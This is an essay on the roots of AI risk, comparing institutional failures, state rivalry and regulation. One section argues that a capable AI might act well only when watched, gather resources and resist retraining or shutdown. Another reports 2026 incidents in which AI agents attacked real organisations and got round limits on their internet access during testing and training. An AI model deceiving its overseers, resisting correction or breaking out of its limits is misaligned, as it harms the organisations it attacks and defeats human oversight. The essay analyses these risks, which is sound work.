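Two accidents can't show how much of the difference was due to each country's institutions. The Soviet Union also ran reactors more like the one at Three Mile Island, and none of them exploded. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers added neutron-absorbing material to the remaining reactors of the same type and made their shutdown systems faster. No reactor of that type has exploded since. A better design can therefore make a reactor much safer in the same society, although institutions influenced which design the Soviet Union built and how long its faults went uncorrected.

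The World Nuclear Association blames Cold War isolation and the resulting lack of any safety culture. The IAEA's findings support much of this explanation, though it also suits an industry that wants to build reactors elsewhere. The findings also show that a society without a consumer market can hide a known danger and then blame the workers.

### How narrow can the change be?

The harm done by alcohol, OxyContin and thalidomide could change a lot without large changes in society. Texas and Ohio had the same national government and the same company selling OxyContin. Britain and the United States were both consumer societies when thalidomide went on sale in Britain but not in the United States. This is strong evidence that a consumer society can make products like these much safer without giving up consumerism.

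The cases are weaker evidence that narrow rules are usually enough, because they are famous partly for their sharp contrasts. The FDA's record is more mixed, since it kept thalidomide off the US market but approved OxyContin.

Rules also need someone who can enforce them against the people who profit from breaking them. Kelsey could delay a company's application because she didn't work for the company and the law gave her a role in the decision. The Soviet nuclear regulator had rules but couldn't stop officials who wanted more electricity. Independence like Kelsey's is hard to create where one party controls the courts, the press and the ministries. These cases support the argument about unequal power more than the one about consumer-oriented values.

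Companies can also try to get rid of a rule that costs them money. Purdue's 1999 budget plan set aside $750,000 for a programme to influence the regulation of opioid prescribing in states with triplicate forms. The documents don't show whether the money had any effect, and electronic monitoring was replacing paper forms anyway. But the forms had an advantage over a rule written in response to OxyContin, because California had introduced them in 1939 and the other four states by 1982, long before Purdue had a billion-dollar product to defend. Scotland tried to introduce its minimum price for alcohol when a large industry already existed to oppose it, and had to wait six years.

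Many of the safeguards in these cases came only after people had been hurt. Britain set up its drug safety committee after thalidomide, and the Soviet Union fixed its reactors after Chernobyl. A society can learn this way if it survives its first disaster, but it might not survive one involving nuclear or biological weapons.

A society also has to notice the harm and find its cause. Doctors took years to identify thalidomide as the cause of deformities in thousands of babies, even though the deformities were obvious and unusual. OxyContin's harm was harder to trace because people had been dying of overdoses before it existed, and many of its later victims died from heroin or fentanyl. Purdue didn't pay its first large fine until 2007, eleven years after the launch. People manipulated by a seller may never find out, and the manipulation won't appear on a death certificate.

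## What if the danger lies in the technology itself, or in rivalry between states?

A country that bans a drug loses little if its neighbour keeps selling it, but giving up a weapon is riskier because the neighbour might keep the same weapon and use it. If AI is more like a weapon than a drug, a country with honest regulators, strong unions and little consumerism might still build dangerous systems because a rival was building them. Powerful AI might also be dangerous no matter who builds it or why. In either case, reforming one society would not be enough to make AI safe.

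### How competition limits choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe turned the worry about rivals into a general theory, "military–economic adaptationism", in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). A society can ignore a new technology until another society uses it to become richer or better armed. The first must then eventually copy it or risk losing land, trade and people. After enough time, nearly all surviving societies use the technology, including many whose members would rather nobody had invented it.

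Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, a leading AI company. In a February 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled a well-known saying that technology doesn't force people to do anything and only opens a door. He answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

Suppose two societies start with equal economies, and one adopts a technology that makes its economy grow 2 per cent a year faster. After ten years, the society that refused has an economy 18 per cent smaller than its rival's, which it can probably tolerate. After a hundred years, the rival's economy is about seven times as large. So a society may have a good deal of choice about whether to refuse such a technology for a decade, but very little about whether to refuse it for a century.

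Dafoe thinks this explains why scholars disagree about determinism. Scholars who study a single invention closely tend to see people making choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. He compares them to people studying waves. Someone who watches ripples can explain them by the wind and falling stones, but only someone who watches the sea level for weeks will notice that it follows the moon.

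The pressure is also hard to see up close because leaders often act before anyone attacks them. A government can work out what would happen if it fell behind, just as an aircraft designer can test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash. The records of its decision may then mention national greatness or progress but no enemy.

One of Dafoe's examples is the British electricity supply, which Hughes compared with Chicago's. Local control suited British politics but was expensive, and Britain eventually adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament set up a body to build the grid, and the grid was running before the war began. Economic pressure therefore probably mattered more than military pressure. Either way, local politics delayed the cheaper system for decades without stopping it.

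Critics of this kind of theory complain that talk of inevitability discourages citizens from imagining anything better. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need to know where their efforts will last and where the system will counteract them. That is reasonable advice, but it also suits any company that would rather not stop developing AI.

A more serious limitation is that the theory predicts which technologies spread, not how much harm they do. Competition may explain why every rich country has cars, but road deaths per person are several times higher in the United States than in Sweden, and differences in how far people drive explain only part of the gap. A country can therefore adopt the same technology as its rivals and make it safer. This is much harder when safeguards reduce speed or power, because competition then discourages them.

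### Do rivals make countries adopt technology faster?

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested whether countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them. In their model, a government chooses how much to promote a new technology. Established firms would lose from the technology and consumers would gain, and each side offers the government support in return for the policy it wants. But all three suffer if the country loses a dispute with a foreign power, and the technology makes losing less likely.

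Suppose a railway would cost canal owners 10 and benefit passengers 6. If nothing else mattered, the owners would outbid the passengers and block it. Now suppose the railway also reduces the expected loss from foreign threats by 1 for each of the three parties. The total benefit is 6 + 3 = 9, still less than the 10 the owners would lose. If the threats double, the total benefit rises to 6 + 6 = 12, and the government builds the railway.

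Threats are greater when power is evenly spread, because closely matched countries are more likely to fight and a small advantage can decide the result. A country facing a much stronger opponent backs down, even if it has a railway.

Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how concentrated power was among countries each year, using each country's share of population, military spending, steel production and the like. When concentration was one standard deviation below its average, use of the technologies per person grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. A similar change in a country's level of democracy made less difference. The link between less concentrated power and faster growth was about 20 per cent stronger when they excluded televisions and cash machines, which do little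 to help a country resist its enemies.

These figures are less certain than they look. The main calculation uses more than 80,000 observations, but power concentration has only one value per year, so it effectively compares only 188 years, each of which tends to resemble the one before. When Milner and Solstad averaged the data by year, allowing for the spread of democracy reduced the estimated effect of concentration by about a third. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption, not after, but something else could have influenced both.

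Sweden shows how the pressure can work. Its parliament refused to fund railways for more than a quarter of a century, and private attempts to build them failed. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, Swedish politicians began to worry about how a war among the great powers might affect them. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. The government soon decided to build the main lines itself, and by the early 1870s it was spending almost 15 per cent of its revenue on railways.

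Rivalry helped decide when Sweden got railways, but it didn't require the state to own the main lines. Politicians in Stockholm chose that. Milner and Solstad measured how fast technologies spread, not what harm they did, so their evidence supports Dafoe's claim about adoption more than it supports the view that domestic institutions can't make a technology safer.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

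Dafoe's main historical example is Japan, which obtained firearms from the Portuguese in 1543 and was soon using them in large numbers in its civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who took power at the start of the seventeenth century, ended those wars. In Dafoe's account, they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and people eventually forgot how. In 1853, the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government was copying Western industry as fast as it could.

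Noel Perrin told a similar story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Kirkus Reviews, Perrin thought it proved that a people could give up a technology they had already adopted. He also concluded that "a no-growth economy" is compatible with a prosperous and civilised life. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but couldn't see how it proved any of this.

Historians of Japan reject much of the story. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, quotes Conrad Totman, who wrote that "guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge, who wrote that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* contrasts the version popular in English with the work of Japanese historians, who have found that villagers kept many guns under licence to hunt and to protect their crops from wild boar. Some Japanese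 domains were trying to cast cannon on Western models before Perry arrived, because they had seen Britain defeat China.

If the historians are right, Japan is a poor example of a society that refused a useful weapon. It used fewer guns in war because it had hardly any wars, and it kept them where they were still useful. But the case fits Dafoe's theory fairly well, because military technology stagnated while there was little competition and changed very quickly once competition returned. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could let its technology stagnate because it was surrounded by sea, and that a country on the plains of Asia couldn't have done so.

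The criticalmaas blog post *No True Scotland* collects examples of other premodern societies whose technology took surprising paths, and argues that societies had more options than we tend to assume. It also discusses whether such cases are still relevant. They are probably less so today, because no country is now as far from its rivals as Japan was in 1700.

Competition between states also didn't decide everything Japan did with its new weapons. Perry's ships gave the Japanese a strong reason to build a modern navy, but they didn't force Japan to invade Manchuria in 1931. The invasion happened in good part because elected politicians couldn't control the army.

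### Nuclear and biological weapons

Neither private property nor central planning prevented states from building nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

Both systems also had close calls. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and most of the safety devices on one of the bombs failed. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged for himself that it was a false alarm. Dafoe suggests that Cold War brinkmanship may have carried more expected harm than the world wars, if the risk of nuclear war is included. These incidents are too few to show which country was running the greater risk, but neither had made its weapons safe.

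Still, competition didn't force every country to get the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Other countries relied on an ally's bombs or accepted the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to restrict nuclear technology, which they could do because they held so much of the world's power. The bomb's need for rare material that is hard to produce in secret also helped. Training AI currently takes huge numbers of advanced chips, but a thief can copy a finished model.

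The same two rivals behaved quite differently over biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. In 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned developing or stockpiling biological weapons, and the Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the full truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

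Anthrax was not a consumer product, so this case is strong evidence against treating the consumer market as the main source of danger. Rivalry with the United States explains part of what the Soviet Union did, especially if its leaders thought the Americans were cheating too, as some later claimed. The convention had no inspectors who could have reassured them. But the Americans faced the same rivalry and ended their own program. The Soviet government could cheat more easily because it controlled the newspapers, the courts and the scientists' careers, which fits the argument about unequal power.

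The American decision is also awkward for Dafoe's theory, because the United States gave up a whole class of weapon and remained the strongest country in the world. A defender could say that biological weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, and that countries fall behind their rivals only when they refuse something useful. That may well be true, but if a technology counts as useful only when the countries that refused it suffered, the theory can't be proved wrong. To test it, someone has to judge how useful a technology is before seeing what happens to the countries that refuse it.

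### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world has by then left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, roughly the present one, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can make governments cooperate, and motives vary so much that a few people want to cause destruction.

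Physicists in the early 1930s had no way of knowing that it was impossible to make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from common materials. If anyone could make one, and one person in a million were willing to use it, 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would be willing. If life in a fair and contented society made people ten times less likely to do it, there would still be 800, more than enough to ruin every large city. Japan was a rich and relatively equal democracy in 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult, after failing to make an effective anthrax weapon, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

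Other black balls would be dangerous even if nobody wanted destruction. A weapon might let whichever state struck first win with few losses, so each state would be afraid to wait. Or the climate might be so sensitive that ordinary people's everyday activities caused a catastrophe, which would be a structural harm. An experiment might also have a disastrous effect that nobody foresaw. Before the first nuclear test, American physicists had to calculate whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

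Bostrom's argument is strong evidence against the idea that any technology would be safe in a good enough society, at least if a good society means one like Denmark. But he still thinks institutions matter. The remedies he discusses include policing effective enough to stop an attack before it happens, and global governance that could make states cooperate. These are larger changes to the world's institutions than most critics of consumer society ask for.

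They could also make power much more unequal. To catch every kitchen bomb-maker, a government would have to watch what nearly everyone did nearly all the time, and a ruler with such a system could suppress almost any opposition. Bostrom recognises the danger of tyranny. Whether the surveillance would be worth it depends on how likely a black ball is, and he doesn't claim to know whether the urn contains one.

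### Why misaligned AI could be dangerous in a good society

Suppose a public health service with no shareholders trains an AI system to shorten waiting times. Its developers can reward only what they can measure, so they reward shorter waiting lists. The system might learn to treat people faster, or to discourage difficult patients from joining the list. If both score equally well in training, the developers can't tell from the score alone which one it has learned.

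The developers of a simple system would probably notice the problem when patients complained. A far more capable system might work out that its developers would retrain it if they noticed, and behave well whenever it thought they were watching. It would have a reason to do this whatever its aim was, because it couldn't pursue that aim after being retrained or switched off. It might try to obtain money, computers or influence for the same reason. This argument applies whoever owns the system, and whether or not advertising or profit is involved, because developers train AI by rewarding behaviour and can't yet reliably tell what aims the training has produced.

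The argument remains partly speculative, because nobody has seen a system powerful enough to escape human control permanently. But researchers have seen milder versions of the problem. Williams and Carroll's models learned to manipulate the few simulated users who were easily fooled, even though the researchers had no commercial motive.

Pueyo assumed that engineers had solved misalignment and argued that competition between firms would still make AI harmful. The misalignment argument is that AI could go wrong even when people have good intentions. The two arguments complement each other, and solving one problem would leave the other unsolved.

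Society can also affect how likely misalignment is. Suppose that over some period misaligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the people who control AI have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent. Perfect engineering would remove the first risk, leaving 10 per cent. A perfect society with the same engineers would remove the second, and if it also gave the engineers enough time to halve the first, the total would fall to 5 per cent. In this example, changing society reduces the risk more than perfecting the engineering does, but it doesn't make AI safe. With different numbers, engineering could easily matter more.

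Companies have a commercial reason to do some safety work, because an assistant that ignores instructions is a bad product. Dafoe suggests that if safety researchers hadn't helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, commercial researchers might have developed it about two years later. Companies have less reason to fix faults that don't hurt today's products. If deception becomes a serious problem only in much more capable systems, they may have little commercial reason to solve it before those systems arrive.

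Dafoe argues that solving alignment may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good outcome. If developers knew that a system was trustworthy only up to a certain level of capability, a coordinated world could agree not to exceed it. But in a divided world, even perfectly aligned AI would serve each great power's side of the conflict. AI systems controlling weapons might also escalate a crisis in minutes, before any leader had time to think. In 2010, simple trading programs reacting to each other helped cause a sudden stock-market crash that none of their owners wanted. Unlike trades, which exchanges can cancel after such a crash, missile strikes cannot be reversed.

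This moves the question from the institutions of one society to those between states, but the two are connected. Democracies have rarely gone to war with each other, and Dafoe has spent part of his career studying why. When Wiblin asked whether Britain really chose its technologies out of fear of a French invasion, Dafoe conceded that military competition had declined a great deal, though he thought national security could still push governments into reform. If domestic institutions help explain why Britain doesn't fear France, they also affect how strong the rivalry between states is.

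### The incidents of 2026

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, apparently to find out how the test would score them. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

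Part of the cause was technical. OpenAI's agents pursued an aim nobody had wanted them to have, and a more careful company might have trained agents with the same flaw. But both companies had also tested powerful systems without making sure they were cut off from the outside world. Anthropic's tests had the wrong settings, an ordinary human mistake. A company less worried about its rivals might have taken more time and caught it.

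OpenAI tightened its controls over the summer, but on 20 September another of its agents got round restrictions on its internet access during training, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This suggests that time alone doesn't fix the problem. The most plausible explanation is a mixture of technical limits and haste, but the evidence for haste is indirect. Comparing these companies with a public laboratory that ran equally capable agents and had no competitors would give better evidence.

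### Can a company afford to stop?

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under its new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

Dafoe's theory would predict this. A company far ahead of its rivals can stop for a while and keep its lead, but one level with them would fall behind, and they might be less careful. The change is also good evidence that competition can weaken a safeguard before anyone has used it. However, it shows only what Anthropic expected to lose by pausing, and a company may exaggerate the losses from something it doesn't want to do.

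Yet that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's newest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks. After the incident in September, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

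So the companies were able to stop despite competition, contrary to a very strict version of the theory. But the summer pauses were short and covered only part of the work. Suppose rivals' systems double in some measure of ability every four months. A company that stops all progress for two weeks falls behind by about 8 per cent, but if it stops for a year, its rivals' systems end up eight times as capable by that measure. The two companies also paused at about the same time, which reduced the disadvantage to each. And they acted after their systems had attacked real organisations, when carrying on could have lost them customers or led to court action.

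The rivalry in these cases was mostly between companies in the same country, and domestic institutions partly produce that kind of rivalry. The American government could require both companies to pause under the same conditions, so neither would lose ground to the other. But it couldn't impose those conditions on a laboratory in China, so a long pause would probably need an agreement between the two governments and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it.

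## What should governments change: practices, incentives or the distribution of power?

Few governments have tried to slow AI down. Most have begun by forbidding particular practices and left companies free to make money much as before. People who doubt this is enough want to make manipulation less profitable, let outsiders inspect AI companies, spread the power that AI gives its owners, or stop organising the economy around growth. The larger changes would deal with more of the causes, but would take longer and meet more resistance.

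### Europe's ban on manipulation

The European Union has banned subliminal advertising on television since 1989. Article 5 of its AI Act extends the idea to AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a regulator must establish that a system on the market or in use employs one of these techniques. The regulator must also show that the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by impairing their judgement so much that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm.

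The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, originally proposed to ban subliminal techniques only if someone intended them to distort behaviour. The European Parliament pushed for a wider ban, and the final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. This matters because a model can learn to manipulate people even if nobody wants it to, as Williams and Carroll's models did. A company can still escape the ban if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

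The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. The ban probably covers a chatbot that steers a poor family to a predatory lender, but not one that talks people into a sponsor's free book, however much it impairs their judgement. If an assistant cost each of 10 million users €20 a year in worse purchases, the ban might not apply despite the €200 million total, because the Commission's guidelines require the effect on each person to be significant. A consumer market would tend to produce this kind of harm, because people rarely notice or complain about losing €20.

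A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. The guidelines' examples include a toy that keeps children interested by setting them riskier and riskier challenges, and a therapy chatbot that gets people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Loneliness isn't one of the listed grounds, so a companion app that pleads with a lonely customer to buy an upgrade would have to fall under the first ban, and a regulator would have to show that the purchase did her significant harm.

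Both bans took effect in February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and they were not well prepared. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In July the EU unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office oversees assistants whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model usually answers to a national authority, so the bodies that were slowest to start work oversee some of the apps most likely to exploit lonely people.

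On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests, one about model safety and security and the other about copyright and training data. Neither concerned the ban on manipulation, although makers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation as one of several large-scale risks. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) had said there was too little experience to judge whether the list of bans should change, and had left AI companions and addictive design to further monitoring.

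Europe moved faster when the harm was visible. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after sexualised images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On 2 December a ban took effect on AI systems that make such images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta the same day about "nudification" apps on their services. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

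The new ban is also easier to apply. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a general-purpose image tool violates the ban if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can check this by trying the tool. Lawmakers could write a ban on manipulation in the same way. They could require developers to test whether an assistant steers people towards sponsors, as Wu and colleagues did with flights and loans, and punish those who found the problem and did not fix it. Regulators could then enforce the ban without first finding a customer who had been harmed.

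Ordinary consumer law already covers some of this. The Italian Competition Authority has investigated three chatbot companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, over the risk that their chatbots would mislead people by making things up. It closed the cases when the companies made commitments, without finding that any had broken the law.

### What California and China forbid

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

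An earlier version of the bill would also have banned chatbots from using unpredictable rewards, as slot machines do, to keep people talking, but legislators removed that provision. The law requires companies to disclose that a companion is an AI and to respond to emergencies, but it doesn't stop them from making adults dependent on their companions.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It forbade companies to design services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing their social lives, and it forbade "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions. Companies would also have to watch for signs of dependence and step in. ByteDance and Alibaba responded before the rules took effect by moving to disable custom human-like agents, the South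 China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026).

| | European Union | California | China (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All kinds of AI systems | Companion chatbots | Human-like AI services |
| Manipulation | Banned if significant harm is likely | No general ban | Banned, including emotional traps |
| Fostering dependence | Banned only if it meets the conditions above | Break reminders for minors | Banned as a design goal |
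| Long sessions | No specific rule | Reminder every three hours for minors | Reminder after two hours |

The Chinese draft comes closest to what critics of consumer society want, though power is very unequal in the state that wrote it. It also bans content that harms national security or honour, terms the authorities can interpret broadly. It restricts manipulation by companies but not by the government, which can go on using AI against protesters. Europe's bans on manipulation apply to public bodies too, though the AI Act exempts military and national security uses. China's rules may protect people best if the main danger is commercial, but they do very little against a ruler who wants to use the same techniques.

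All three systems depend on someone describing the bad practice in advance. If a company is told not to plead with lonely customers to stay, it will still have the same incentive to keep them and can look for another way to do it.

### Making manipulation less profitable

The European Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative and addictive design "predictably" follows from business models that depend on keeping people engaged. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* suggests that the act prohibit AI companions that earn more from advertising when users are addicted. This would ban a business model instead of a design technique, and an inspector could check compliance from the company's accounts.

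A tax would do the same thing more gently. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), Acemoglu and Johnson propose a 50 per cent tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. The nearest precedent is the Gothenburg system, which left spirits on sale but gave bar managers no commission for selling them.

How well this would work depends on where the rest of a company's money comes from. Consider again the assistant that earns 1 for good advice and 3 for bad, and loses 20 in future business when a user notices the bad advice and leaves. Without a tax, giving bad advice pays if fewer than 10 per cent notice. Suppose the tax covers these commissions. If future business consists of commissions too, the tax halves its value as well, and bad advice pays if

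1.5 − 10d > 0.5

where d is the share of users who notice. The limit on d is still 10 per cent, so the tax hasn't made the owner any more honest. If future business consists of subscriptions, which the tax doesn't touch, bad advice pays only if 1.5 − 20d > 0.5, and the limit falls to 5 per cent.

The tax would do more to change a company's business model. Suppose a company can earn $10 a month from each user through advertising or $7 through subscriptions. A 50% tax on advertising revenue would leave it $5, so subscriptions would become the better choice. But a company that sells subscriptions still gains from flattering its users, and some people who now use a free assistant couldn't afford to pay. A small company with a very manipulative app would also fall below the $500 million threshold.

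Governments that have tried such taxes have kept them low. Austria charges 5 per cent on online advertising and Maryland at most 10. Canada dropped a 3 per cent tax on digital services in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A 50 per cent rate would probably be possible only in the United States or with its agreement.

Another proposal would make companies owe their users a duty of loyalty, like the one investment advisers in the United States owe their clients. A company would breach this duty if its assistant recommended a worse product to earn a commission, even if nobody noticed and the loss was small. The duty would therefore cover the smaller harms that the EU's requirement of significant harm leaves out.

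Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. If a company depends on targeted advertising, its directors can't serve both shareholders and users faithfully. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the essay on Schneier's website, addresses this conflict by proposing that companies should owe duties to people besides their majority shareholders. But managers who answer to everyone can defend almost any decision as good for somebody. A narrow duty not to take money for advice would be easier to enforce, but the industry would lose much of its possible income. The US Congress has considered bills that would impose a duty of loyalty on online companies but hasn't passed one.

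Liability lets companies try a practice but makes them pay when it hurts someone. Carmakers and drug companies have operated under it for decades. When 5 per cent of users notice, bad advice earns the assistant's owner 1 unit more per user than good advice. If one user in a hundred wins a lawsuit, each award has to exceed 100 units to remove that gain, and if only one in a thousand wins, it has to exceed 1,000. Liability therefore works badly for small hidden losses unless the law sets a high minimum payment, as California's does for companion chatbots, or lets customers sue together.

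Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new EU directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation if a defective product injures them or damages their property, and the directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury. It doesn't cover overpaying for a flight. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made some other claims easier to prove.

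### Letting outsiders look

Most of these rules depend on someone being able to find out what a company is doing. Transcripts alone rarely show that, so an inspector also needs to see the company's instructions, training methods and test results.

Illinois has passed a law on outside audits of AI developers, while the federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that no court can enforce. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

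An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to report favourable results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

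The Gujarat experiment didn't change who owned the factories or what they sold. But smoke from a chimney is easier to measure than a model's tendency to manipulate people, and Gujarat already had a legal limit on emissions and a regulator who could punish a factory for exceeding it. An auditor of an AI company may find a serious fault and have nobody to report it to except the company's own board. Chernobyl's control rods had the same problem, because their designer knew of the flaw and didn't fix it.

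Trump said he would choose someone to oversee the accord, but an overseer who answers to the president would find it hard to object if the president misused AI.

### Spreading power

The United States broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, and some critics want to do the same to AI companies. Schneier's essay calls for strong enforcement of antitrust law, which limits monopolies. If several independent companies sell good AI, it is harder for any one of them to control what people believe or for a president to rely on a single obedient supplier.

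But breaking up a monopoly creates competitors, and Akerlof and Shiller argued that competitors copy each other's tricks. Antitrust therefore helps more with concentrated power than with manipulation. It may also worsen the race between companies, since competitors may take more risks to stay ahead.

Antitrust enforcement is also slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. When the judge decided on remedies in September 2025, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had meanwhile begun to compete with search.

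A public model can give people an alternative to commercial assistants without a court case. Apertus, the Swiss public model, came out in September 2025, and anyone can download it. Public broadcasting is the closest precedent. In the earlier example of two assistants, a subsidy of 1 per recommendation would make the honest one free too, and people who distrusted a commercial assistant could use the honest one instead.

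Apertus is far less capable than the leading commercial models, though, and most people will want the assistant that works best. A government would have to keep spending to keep its model close to the commercial ones. It would also have to stop ministers from interfering with the answers, or the assistant might end up promoting the ruling party, as Poland's public television did under Law and Justice.

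Workers can get a share of power without owning part of the company. Since 2021, German law has let a works council bring in an outside expert, at the employer's expense, when it has to assess the use of AI. The law does little for job seekers and nothing for customers.

O'Neill and colleagues want to go further and turn the leading AI companies into collectively owned not-for-profit bodies, because they say cooperatives and businesses run for a social purpose seem to serve people's needs better than shareholder-owned companies. But OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, and reorganised in 2025 so that its non-profit foundation owned only about a quarter of the business. Its original legal form did not withstand the cost of competing. A non-profit form might last if the law required it of every competitor, or if a government paid for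 the computers. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest nationalising AI development or creating an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics.

### Does wider access make power more equal?

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, doubts that giving everyone the same model would prevent a few people from controlling AI. Selling police handcuffs to everyone doesn't make the power to arrest people more equal, because only the police have the legal right to use them. Similarly, an employee can't turn an AI surveillance system on her boss. Many AI tools are most useful to people who already have legal authority, money or data.

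Shevlane also points out that "democratising" AI can mean letting everyone use a model as they like, or letting people decide together how everyone can use it. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download achieves the first but makes the second much harder, because no later vote can change what people do with their copies.

He prefers that developers keep models on their own computers and let people use them under rules. A developer can then refuse certain uses, shut out people who break the rules, or withdraw an ability that proves dangerous. It could refuse to serve a government that wanted the model for political repression. Outside researchers could test the model without getting a copy.

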